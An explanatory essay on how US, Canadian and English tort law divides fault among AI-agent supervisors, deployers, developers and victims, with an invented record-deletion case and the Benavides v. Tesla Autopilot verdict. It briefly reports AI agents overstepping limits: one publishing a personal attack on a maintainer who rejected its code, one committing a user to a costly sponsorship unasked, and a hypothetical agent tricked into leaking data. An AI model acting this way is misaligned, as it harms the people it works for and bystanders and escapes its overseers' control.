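# Apportioning fault between a supervising human and an AI agent

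## What does a human supervisor of an AI agent do, and who can be at fault when harm follows?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as driving a car or running commands on a computer, with limited human direction. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots. If you ask a chatbot to draft an email, it produces text that you may or may not send, but if you tell an agent to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference, it may search the airlines, compare prices, enter your card details and complete the purchase before you have looked at anything.

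Organisations that use AI agents often have a human supervisor, someone assigned or expected to watch the agent and to stop or correct it. Sometimes the supervisor does not stop the agent soon enough, because of inattention, lack of time or misplaced trust, and someone loses money, property or their life. A court may then have to divide the loss between the supervisor and the companies that built and deployed the agent.

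Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which comes from research on how people work with machines, divides the supervisor's job into five functions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI agents. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the agent what to do by configuring and prompting it, monitors its work, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result. Arguments about fault tend to centre on monitoring and intervening, but a supervisor who gives an agent vague instructions, or access to files it does not need, has arguably erred before monitoring begins. Baum and colleagues also note that the more closely supervisors check an agent's work, the less they gain by delegating it.

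### Approving, watching and taking over

How much a supervisor can prevent depends a good deal on what happens if they do nothing. Three common arrangements differ on this point.

In one form of supervision, the human approves each action. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode that works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program stops and asks for permission, with a request called an approval prompt, before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. Codex, a rival agent from OpenAI, combines a similar approval policy with a "sandbox", a set of technical limits on what the agent can do, such as where it can write files. If the supervisor ignores an approval prompt, the action does not happen. So when a prompted action causes harm, a person has approved it, and there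 is usually a record of the approval.

In another, the agent acts without asking while the human watches and may interrupt. The familiar example is a car that steers itself and controls its own speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and this is Level 2. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the driver's job at Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* specifies that the driver must continually monitor the driving environment and always be ready to steer, brake or accelerate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' trade group, says the driver must be ready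 to take control "with or without warning". Because the agent carries on unless the human intervenes, a supervisor's fault here will usually be an omission.

In the remaining arrangement, SAE Level 3 or conditional automation, the system does all of the driving and the human must take over when it issues a "request to intervene". A feature meant only for traffic jams might issue one as the jam clears. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online plain-language guide to the SAE standard, explains that at Level 2 you are driving with assistance, while at Level 3 you are not driving but will need to if prompted. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a mechanical failure or similar event may also require the human to take over even though the feature issues no request. Such events are rare, but the Level 3 driver still has a duty to notice them without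 being prompted.

Writers on oversight often call the approving human "in the loop" and the watching human "on the loop". The boundary is not firm, and a person using one product can move between the two roles in an afternoon. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in a mode where a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the program goes back to asking the user. This is roughly equivalent to an automated car's request that its driver intervene. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on).

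The SAE levels describe features rather than whole cars, and specify who steers, who watches and who stands by. They do not determine who is liable for harm. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats a developer's choice of level as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. It defines "driving" as paying attention so as to steer, brake and accelerate as needed, and notes that this plain sense is narrower than the standard's and may be narrower than the law's. A carmaker that sells a feature as Level 2 has told its customer to monitor the road. A court would have to decide separately whether the customer was negligent in failing to do so and whether the carmaker was negligent in expecting it.

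### Negligence, defective products and moral blame

The relevant law is mostly tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) stresses in its account of liability for AI agents that tort claims do not depend on a contract. A pedestrian can therefore sue a carmaker they have never dealt with. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges made most of it case by case.

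Negligence is the most general tort. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) breaks it into four elements, all of which the injured party must ordinarily prove:

- Duty: the defendant owed the injured party some level of care. Motorists, for example, owe reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of that care.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between the two was direct enough. Defendants normally answer only for harm that they could reasonably have anticipated.
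- Damage: the injured party suffered a kind of harm for which courts give compensation.

Breach and causation both depend on what a person in the supervisor's position could have done. Suppose a Level 2 driver is looking at a phone when the car steers towards a stopped lorry that has only just come into view. The driver was careless, but if an attentive driver could not have braked in time either, then looking at the phone did not cause the crash, and a negligence claim based on it should fail. A claim that the driver should never have switched the system on there would be separate. The test for breach is what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and Interface lists academic research on human-computer interaction among the sources courts consult to decide what care was reasonable. Measurements of how well people supervise machines could therefore be evidence.

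Under product liability, a person injured by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller without proving that the seller was careless, provided the product was defective when sold and the defect caused the injury. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) says that strict liability "focuses on the product itself". In practice, the line between product liability and negligence is less clear. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes product liability as a mix of stricter and more negligence-like rules that varies from place to place. It is also not obvious that a coding agent is a "product", a question that Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) treats separately. The distinction still matters for supervisors, because a car may be defective and its driver careless in the same crash, and proof of one does not disprove the other.

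Moral blame differs from negligence. Negligence is judged against a standard of conduct, and a tired, well-meaning person can fall below it. Conversely, someone may owe a moral account of what happened without having been negligent. Baum and colleagues defend what they call strict moral answerability, the view that the person who set an agent to work must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because he or she had an earlier chance to take precautions. This view concerns who owes whom an explanation and leaves open who should pay. The public can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator is blamed for a system that he or she barely controlled.

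### Why "the AI's fault" has to become somebody else's

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be held liable for a crash or a deletion, even though "the AI's fault" may accurately describe what went wrong. The Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or another kind of person, such as a company, and forbids state bodies to grant or recognise it in artificial intelligence. Something with no legal obligations owes no duty of care, so a negligence claim against it fails at the first element. An AI system also owns nothing with which to pay a judgment.

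The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws similar to Utah's in Idaho (2022) and North Dakota (2023). The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records another in Tennessee, enacted in April 2026, under which the word "person" in the state's code does not include AI or software. A bill in Ohio would go further by covering assets. According to the Ohio Legislature's analysis of the bill as introduced, an AI system could not own property, and any assets associated with it would legally belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The Regulatory Review's article criticizes these laws as premature and too categorical about AI consciousness. It proposes making legislators revisit them after some years, but does not propose letting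 companies transfer their liability to their software.

A company might concede that the software cannot pay for the harm but argue that nobody else should either, because the software acted on its own. Yao reports that California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

Some scholars propose that a court ask whether the AI agent behaved as a negligent person would and, if so, hold its user or developer liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. Ramakrishnan argues that the court would then be judging the wrong party's conduct. For example, a model might tell a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because it looked the answer up in a database its developer supplied. The model may have behaved quite reasonably given that information, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would be absurd if that excused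 the developer for supplying a bad database. This seems right, and it applies to supervision too. An agent's bad behavior can be useful evidence of what its developer or supervisor should have foreseen, but the court divides fault between the developer and the supervisor.

### Who is left

Any of the four remaining parties may be at fault. The supervisor may have been careless in monitoring or intervening. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, may have been careless itself, for example by giving the agent too much access or the supervisor too much to watch. If the deployer employs the supervisor, it is generally also liable for the supervisor's negligence in the course of the job, under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*. The developer, the company that builds the AI system (for a car, the manufacturer), may face claims of negligence or of selling a defective product.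 The victim may also have contributed to the loss.

One party can fill several of these roles. A private motorist using Level 2 driving automation has no separate deployer, and a company that tests its own self-driving cars with hired safety drivers is both developer and deployer. Several firms can also share the developer role. One may train the underlying model, another may write the software that lets it use tools, and a third may supply the data.

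Who suffers the loss matters a great deal. Yao recounts a February 2026 incident in which a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The maintainer had not chosen to use the agent and had no say over its settings. In another of Yao's cases, the supervisor was also, at least in part, the victim. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

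Herbosch treats liability for a person's voluntary reliance on an AI agent separately from the liability of developers and deployers to outsiders. This makes sense because an outsider usually has several possible defendants and has not been careless. A supervisor who sues the developer has to explain why he or she did not stop the agent, and will often have accepted terms of use that limit the developer's liability. A business whose own employee was supervising is in much the same position, since courts normally count the employee's carelessness against the employer. Different rules apply to employees who are physically hurt at work, who in the United States usually claim workers' compensation instead of suing their employer.

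### The engineer and the deleted records

The following invented case involves all four parties. A software firm looks after a client's business records. One of its engineers asks a coding agent, built by another company, to delete some old test files. The firm has set the agent to request approval before each command. Later in the session, the agent proposes a command that would delete the folder holding the client's live records. The approval prompt shows the full command but doesn't mark it as more dangerous than the earlier ones. The engineer approves it. The command deletes the folder, nobody has a backup, and the client loses records worth $1,000,000.

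The engineer is the supervisor, the firm is the deployer, the agent's maker is the developer and the client is the victim. Nobody meant any harm, but the client could complain about each of the others. The engineer could have read the command. The firm let an agent with a routine cleaning job access live records and kept no copy of them. The developer built an agent that confused live records with test files, and a prompt that gave no sign of this mistake. All three may respond that the client should have kept a copy of such valuable records. Each complaint amounts to negligence only if there was a duty, a breach, causation and damage. Because the engineer was doing the firm's work, the firm will generally be liable for any negligence by the engineer as well as its own.

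The type of loss could also determine whom the client can sue. American courts are reluctant to compensate "pure" economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan explains that a negligence claim for such loss normally requires a contract or some other special relationship between the parties. This example assumes that the court treats the records as the client's property and their deletion as damage to it. Otherwise, the client could still sue the firm under their contract, but might have no negligence claim against the developer because they have no contract.

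## How do comparative-fault rules divide a loss?

The client in the invented case has lost records worth $1,000,000, and the engineer, the firm, the developer and the client have each been careless. In most American states, a court divides the loss in two steps. A jury, or a judge sitting without one, first gives each party at fault a percentage, called a fault share, so that the shares add up to 100%. The state's apportionment rules then convert the shares into sums of money. Suppose the jury puts 35% on the developer, 30% on the firm for its own carelessness, 25% on the engineer and 10% on the client. Depending on the state, the client could recover anything from nothing to $900,000.

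The usual reference on both steps is the *Apportionment of Liability* volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics. Its Restatements set out judge-made law as numbered rules, which courts often follow but don't have to. The volume doesn't cover many suits over purely financial loss, so the assumption that deleting the client's records counts as property damage matters here too.

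### From carelessness to a percentage

Section 8 of the Restatement bases fault shares on the nature of each person's risk-creating conduct and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. Bublick (2003) notes in *The End Game of Tort Reform* that the factors include the person's intent and individual abilities and disabilities, as well as whether the conduct was reasonable. A junior engineer who fails the same standard of care as a veteran might therefore receive a smaller share.

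The Restatement doesn't assign weights to the factors, and they can conflict. The engineer approved one command without reading it, probably without any sense of danger, which is fairly mild carelessness, but the deletion followed immediately. The firm's decision to give the agent access to live records came earlier and was less directly connected to the loss, but it was deliberate, and the people who made it had time to think. A jury could reasonably assign the larger share of fault to either the engineer or the firm. Scholars have proposed formal measures of each party's contribution, but juries ordinarily rely on judgment.

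Canadian courts give less weight to causation. According to the UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, the provinces divide fault by relative blameworthiness, meaning how far each party departed from the standard of care, and not by how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the loss. Courts consider, among other factors, the opportunity to avoid the accident. Under a British Columbia judgment quoted by the legal-research company Alexi, the party who is negligent first will usually be more at fault than one whose negligence results from the initial fault, and a deliberate departure from safety rules may be worse than an imperfect reaction to a crisis. Both points tend to help supervisors, who usually come last in the chain of events and may have only seconds to react. They would not help an engineer who had switched off the approval prompts against company policy.

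In England, the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 lets a court reduce a careless victim's damages by the amount it considers "just and equitable", given the victim's share of responsibility. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has issued a non-binding statement on how English law applies to AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel takes the size of the reduction to depend on how much the victim was at fault and how much that fault contributed to the harm, which is close to section 8. One of the panel's examples is a user who fails to intervene when an AI system's errors first appear.

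The comparison is harder when the developer is liable for a product defect, because it is not obvious what 35% of the "fault" would mean for a developer that was not careless. Bublick notes that the Restatement's commentary concedes that negligence and strict liability have no common measure, but defends the comparison because juries routinely compare such things. Some legislatures require it. Pennsylvania's apportionment statute, for example, expressly covers strict liability.

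Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* tries to avoid the problem by comparing causes instead of faults. The proposal combines the broader approach of the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute, with a judgment about how the world would have differed without each cause. Jurors probably would not find this any easier. In practice, the problem may be less severe for design defects, because many states judge a design partly by whether a reasonable alternative was available. The client's complaint that the developer should have designed its prompt to flag dangerous commands is much the same whether the client calls it negligence or a defect.

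### What the victim's own fault costs

Under the old common-law rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. Vandall's *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* traces the rule's decline. In 1910, Mississippi passed the first general statute replacing it, but only seven states had such statutes by the mid-1960s. More than forty states had abandoned the rule by the early 1980s. In 2000, it survived only in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia. Where the rule applies, the client's failure to keep a copy of its records would defeat its whole negligence claim.

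Most states replaced the rule with some form of comparative fault. In its pure form, the victim's recovery is

recoverable damages = total loss × (100% − victim's fault share).

Some states use a pure comparative-fault rule, which reduces a victim's recovery by the victim's share of the fault. A victim with a $1,000,000 loss can recover $900,000 if he or she is 10% at fault, and $100,000 even if he or she is 90% at fault. Other states use a modified rule, which works the same way up to a cutoff. Under a 50% bar, a victim who is 50% or more at fault recovers nothing. Under a 51% bar, a victim recovers nothing only if he or she is more than 50% at fault. The two bars give different results only when the victim is exactly 50% at fault. A victim with a $1,000,000 loss would then recover $500,000 under a 51% bar and nothing under a 50% bar.

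When there are several defendants, the outcome also depends on whose fault the court compares with the plaintiff's. In *Elder v. Orluck*, a Pennsylvania case that Vandall describes, the plaintiff was 25% at fault, one defendant 60% and the other 15%. The 15% defendant argued that it owed nothing because it was less to blame than the plaintiff. The state's Supreme Court disagreed and compared the plaintiff's share with the defendants' combined share.

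The client's 10% share is well below either bar. The bars matter more when the supervisor's own employer suffers the loss. Suppose the deleted records belonged to the software firm, which sues the developer for the same $1,000,000. Because the engineer's carelessness counts against the firm, the firm's share is 30% plus 25%, or 55%. With no client involved, the developer's share is 45%. The firm would recover $450,000 under a pure rule and nothing under either bar. The English Act has no bar, so an English court that accepted the same percentages would also award $450,000.

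Now suppose a more sympathetic jury assigns the engineer 19% instead of 25% and adds the difference to the developer's share. The firm's share falls to 49%, and under either bar it now recovers $510,000. A modest disagreement about how much the engineer could have been expected to notice therefore changes the firm's recovery by about half a million dollars. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such jumps "cliffs", although the mock jurors in its experiment rarely moved a share from one side of a cliff to the other.

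### Who has to pay the client

In the original case, the client can recover $900,000, but it still has to collect the money. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own fault share: the developer $350,000, the firm $300,000 and the engineer $250,000. If one defendant can't pay, the client doesn't recover that share.

Under joint and several liability, the client may collect the whole $900,000 from any one of them, though it can't collect the same loss twice. Vandall traces the doctrine to an English case of 1613 about people who had acted together. American courts later extended it to people who acted independently but caused one indivisible injury. The deletion is indivisible because no one can say which files the engineer lost and which the developer lost. If the engineer had also wiped a different folder by hand the week before, a court could separate that loss and charge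 it to the engineer alone.

The usual argument for joint liability is that an innocent victim should not bear the risk that one wrongdoer cannot pay. Bublick quotes a Pennsylvania lawyer, Jay Silverblatt, who explained the idea to state legislators with a story about five boys, himself included, throwing rocks. If one rock broke a neighbour's window, Silverblatt supposed, his mother would send him to buy a new pane and tell him to take up the cost with the other four.

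Critics of joint liability can point to *Walt Disney World v. Wood*. A woman was injured on a racing-car ride when her fiancé's car bumped into hers. The jury put 14% of the fault on her, 85% on him and 1% on Disney. The couple had since married, and because one spouse could not make the other pay, Disney had to cover 86% of the damages, or about $75,000. Vandall regards the case as rare and the movement to limit joint liability as an overreaction to it. Vandall argues that the woman would not have been hurt if Disney had designed the ride carefully, and that Disney was much better placed than its visitors to assess the danger. Vandall has a point, since a 1% share of the fault means that Disney was much less to blame than the fiancé, not that it caused only 1% of the injury. Still, Disney had to pay 86 times its share, which is hard to describe as dividing the loss by fault.

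Joint liability is less harsh if the defendant who pays can recover some of the money from the others, which is called contribution. If the developer pays the client $900,000, it can seek $300,000 from the firm and $250,000 from the engineer, which brings its own cost back to $350,000. The client gets paid promptly, but the developer must pursue the others and bear the risk that they can't pay.

This arrangement is the general rule in England. Defendants who are liable for the same damage are each liable to the victim for all of it, after any reduction under the 1945 Act. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 then lets the one who pays recover a "just and equitable" amount from the rest, based on their responsibility for the damage. Developers and deployers can also agree in advance how to share losses, so Nguyen and colleagues regard the division between them as largely a matter for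 contract law. Such a contract will not usually bind the client, and an engineer is unlikely to have any say in it.

American states have adopted various compromises, and the Restatement offers five "tracks" without choosing among them. Two are full joint and several liability and purely several liability. A third makes defendants jointly liable but redistributes any share that the victim can't collect. A fourth imposes joint liability only on defendants whose share of fault reaches some threshold, such as 50% or 60%. The last makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for losses such as pain and suffering. Vandall argues that the tracks are really tort reform for the benefit of defence lawyers and insurers. The Restatement's sponsors might reply that states had already adopted different rules. Still, the choice of track can matter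 more to a victim than a few percentage points of fault.

### Adding the engineer's share to the firm's

According to *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine* (Geistfeld, 2024), the most common form of vicarious liability is the rule that makes the firm liable for the engineer's negligence at work. Section 13 of the Restatement applies the same principle to apportionment, making an employer liable for its employee's entire share of the fault, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. Lawyers say the law "imputes" the employee's share to the employer.

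The firm in the running case is therefore liable for 55% of the loss, 30% for its own carelessness and 25% for the engineer's. Under several liability, it owes $550,000. The engineer remains personally liable for $250,000 of this, but the client will normally seek payment from the firm, which is more likely to have the money or insurance. Imputation has a larger effect if the state imposes joint liability at a 50% threshold. The firm's own 30% would not have reached the threshold, but if the court adds the engineer's 25%, the firm can be made to pay the whole $900,000, including the $350,000 that the jury attributed to the developer.

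In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania appeal court added an employee's share of fault to her employer's. A union had given its employee Tina Johnson a car for work. Her husband Cleveland, who had drunk about 120 ounces of beer and had no valid licence, drove the car and hit Keith Spencer on a pedestrian crossing, causing permanent brain damage. The jury put 36% of the fault on the husband, 19% on Tina Johnson and 45% on the union, and set the damages at nearly $13 million. Under Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act, a defendant in most cases owes only its own share, but one with at least 60% of the total liability owes the full amount. The trial judge held the union to its 45%, or about $5.8 million. The appeal court added Tina Johnson's 19%, which brought the union's share to 64% and made it liable for all the damages.

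The court's reasoning for the 64% figure is open to question. The jury was never asked whether Tina Johnson was acting within the scope of her job, and the court accepted that she had driven to the gathering for personal reasons. It relied on her being on call around the clock and needing to have the car with her. It also resolved the ambiguity in the verdict against the union, which could have asked for a specific question on the form but did not. If an engineer approves a command while doing the firm's work, the engineer's fault is much easier to impute to the firm.

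Panella's alternative reason, which may have had more influence, was that the Fair Share Act applies only when the victim's own negligence is at issue, and nobody had suggested that Spencer was careless. The law firm Marshall Dennehey says this part of the opinion is arguably non-binding but that Pennsylvania courts have treated it as binding. Tort Talk's *Corrected Link to Fair Share Act Decision by the Pennsylvania Superior Court* (2021) reported that *Spencer* settled, so no higher court got to correct this part of the opinion in that case.

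The alternative reason would make a big difference to the client. At 10% fault, the client falls under the Act, and because the firm's combined 55% is below Pennsylvania's 60% threshold, the firm would owe only $550,000. If the client had been blameless, the firm could have owed the entire $1,000,000. Failing to keep a copy would therefore cost the client $100,000 if the developer can pay its share and $450,000 if it can't.

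The law on imputation may also change. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court will consider whether an employer can be vicariously liable when the jury has not found any individual employee liable. The jury in *Spencer* did find Tina Johnson negligent, so a ruling for employers on that point would not necessarily undo the addition of her share. But it might give plaintiffs a reason to keep the supervisor as a named defendant, even when they only want the employer's money.

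### When the developer cannot pay

Now suppose the developer is a bankrupt start-up with no insurance to cover the claim. Under several liability, the client bears the developer's $350,000 share, and under full joint liability, the firm does. Under reallocation, all the remaining parties, including the client, divide it in proportion to their fault.

If *u* is the share that nobody can collect, a party with fault share *s* bears *s* / (1 − *u*) of the loss. With the developer's 35% uncollectible, the remaining shares add up to 65%, so the client bears 10/65 of the loss, or about $154,000, instead of $100,000. The client recovers the other $846,000 or so from the firm, which pays about $462,000 for its own share and $385,000 for the engineer's.

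The table shows what the client gets when the developer can't pay, assuming that the court adds the engineer's share of the fault to the firm's and that the state allows a victim who is 10% at fault to recover damages.

| Rule for multiple defendants | Client recovers from the firm | Unpaid part of the $900,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Several liability | $550,000 | $350,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $0 |
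| Joint liability at 50% fault or more | $900,000 | $0 |
| Joint liability at 60% fault or more | $550,000 | $350,000 |
| Joint liability for economic losses only | $900,000 | $0 |
| Joint liability with reallocation | about $846,000 | about $54,000 |

The Uniform Apportionment of Tort Responsibility Act, a 2002 model statute that Bublick discusses, also uses reallocation. Vandall objects that this approach reduces a victim's recovery merely because someone else is insolvent. That would be a good objection if it happened to a blameless victim, but such a victim has a share of zero and loses nothing when the court reallocates among the parties at fault. For a victim who was partly to blame, reallocation seems fairer than either extreme. It is less attractive to the firm, which pays $296,000 more than its combined share because the developer can no longer pay.

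### When a human's failure ends the developer's liability

These calculations assume that the developer keeps some share of the fault. A developer would rather argue that the human's failure to stop the agent was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of all liability. If that argument succeeds, the developer's share falls from 35% to zero, and the jury divides the fault among the others.

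The modern test is in section 34 of the Restatement's volume on physical harm, which Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) quote. When someone else's independent act also causes the harm, a party is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful. In the approval prompt, displaying a destructive command exactly like a harmless one would be careless because a busy person may approve it without noticing the difference. The engineer did just that, so the approval should reduce the developer's share but not eliminate it.

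*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, collects cases that reach different results on whether a later act relieves an earlier party of liability. It quotes Judge Richard Posner's observation that a hospital which fails to watch a patient known to be suicidal can't escape liability by blaming the suicide, because the hospital's duty was to prevent it. By contrast, in *Braun v. New Hope Township*, a farmer broke a "road closed" sign with a tractor. The township found out and put the sign back, but it was shorter than before and stood at the side of the road instead of in the middle. When an accident happened there a month later, the court held that the township's negligent repair relieved the farmer of liability.

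The township had learned about the danger and taken charge of it. An older rule on omissions, section 452 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, fits this distinction well. Another person's failure to prevent the harm does not ordinarily relieve the original wrongdoer, but it can if the duty to prevent the harm has shifted entirely to that person. Suppose the firm discovers that the agent confuses live records with test files, takes it out of service, and assures the developer that it will not use the agent again until it has separated the two. A month later, a manager puts the agent back to work without changing anything. The developer would have a much better argument here than it has against an engineer who overlooked one line in a prompt. Telling the user to supervise the agent should not be enough to shift the duty, because a developer could then escape liability for foreseeable lapses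 by adding a sentence to the manual.

Courts used to treat deliberate misconduct differently from carelessness. In *Watson v. Kentucky*, a railway's negligence had caused petrol to spill into a street. The court held that the railway would not be liable if someone had set fire to the petrol on purpose, but could be if someone had ignited it by carelessly lighting a cigar. Most courts now ask in both situations whether the later act was foreseeable. The *Texas Law Review* note also describes a shift towards asking whether the harm was among the risks that made the conduct careless, rather than whether the risk of that harm alone would have made it careless. More harms count as foreseeable under this approach.

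The shift weakens one argument that developers of learning systems might make, that nobody could have predicted exactly what their software would do. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, throwing a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The contractor could hardly have anticipated that sequence, but the exact manner of the accident did not have to be foreseeable, so the court let a jury decide whether the contractor was liable for failing to secure the site.

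Under a related rule, section 14 of the Restatement, a defendant who fails in a specific duty to protect someone from an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own. Bublick discusses a Nebraska case in which a sheriff's department failed to protect Teena Brandon after Brandon reported a rape, and the attackers murdered Brandon within the week. The trial court assigned 85% of the non-economic damages to the murderers, leaving the county to pay about $17,000, but Nebraska's Supreme Court reversed that division. If an outsider deliberately tricked a coding agent into leaking a client's data, the same rule could make a developer liable for the outsider's share if the developer had negligently failed to guard against that kind of attack. The rule does not cover merely careless wrongdoers, so an engineer whose whole job was to stop the agent's mistakes can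 still ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the developer who made those mistakes likely.

The *Texas Law Review* note predicts that superseding cause will rarely relieve AI developers completely, and that human carelessness will instead reduce their shares. This seems right for most cases where the supervising human failed to intervene. Courts had more reason to let a slightly careless defendant off entirely when they had to choose between full liability and none, and now they can assign a small percentage instead. But a smaller share may not help a developer much in a state with full joint liability, where it could still have to pay the whole judgment and then seek contribution from an engineer with modest savings.

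## How have courts split fault between drivers and driving automation?

Courts have rarely split fault between drivers and driving automation. The clearest example of a split is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla. According to Insurance Journal, the August 2025 verdict was the first from a federal jury about a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system for steering and speed control. Other cases have mostly ended in settlements, in verdicts that didn't address how to divide fault, or in criminal courts, which don't assign percentages of fault.

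### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), written by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida shortly before the trial, describes a crash in Key Largo on the night of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

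Nobody disputed that McGee had been careless. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. A car travelling at 62 mph takes about 11 seconds to cover that distance, so an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to stop. McGee also testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to notice stop signs.

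Some facts also counted against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned McGee about them nor braked. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off, displaying a visual alert but giving no explanation. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers activate it on roads like this one.

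McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the fatal trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded this behaviour, but the company did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

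McGee's expectations of the car are less clear. He understood that it was not self-driving and would not stop at stop signs, but he thought it would stop for a parked car. A driver can accept responsibility for driving and still count on the car to catch his mistakes, and the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design encouraged that reliance.

### What the plaintiffs claimed

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (carelessly making false statements that others rely on). Midpage's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), reports that Judge Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims before trial. The jury therefore could not hold Tesla liable for the marketing itself.

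The marketing still mattered as background. A Tesla commercial had stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had predicted in 2017 that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. There was no evidence that McGee had come across either statement, although he had probably watched online videos of people driving Teslas hands-free. The jurors heard some of Musk's statements over Tesla's objection. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, notes that the court had criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of his statements out of context.

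The plaintiffs alleged three design defects. Tesla had not used "geofencing", a location-based limit that would have stopped Autopilot from working on Card Sound Road. The car monitored the driver's attention through his hands on the wheel instead of using a camera to track his gaze. Its automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles outside its lane. On the warning claim, the plaintiffs argued that drivers struggled to find the warnings in a manual that existed only on the car's touchscreen.

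Florida courts test a design by what ordinary consumers would expect and by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, explains that Bloom thought the plaintiffs could win under either test. In Bloom's view, a reasonable jury could find that consumers don't expect a system to switch on in conditions it wasn't designed for, and that stricter limits on where it could operate might have reduced foreseeable misuse.

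### From 33% to $243 million

According to the verdict form, which Hanson Bridgett cites, the jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed only its own share of these sums, as under several liability:

33% × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million.

Of this, $19.47 million went to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, for a total of $242.57 million.

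McGee's 67% share of the fault came to $86.43 million, but the verdict did not require him to pay it because he had settled separately with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. This makes the 67% figure less reliable than it looks. Tesla had reason to argue for a higher share and the plaintiffs for a lower one, but McGee had nothing at stake in the verdict and no lawyer at the trial defending him. A supervisor who was still a defendant might have called their own experts on how well people monitor automated systems.

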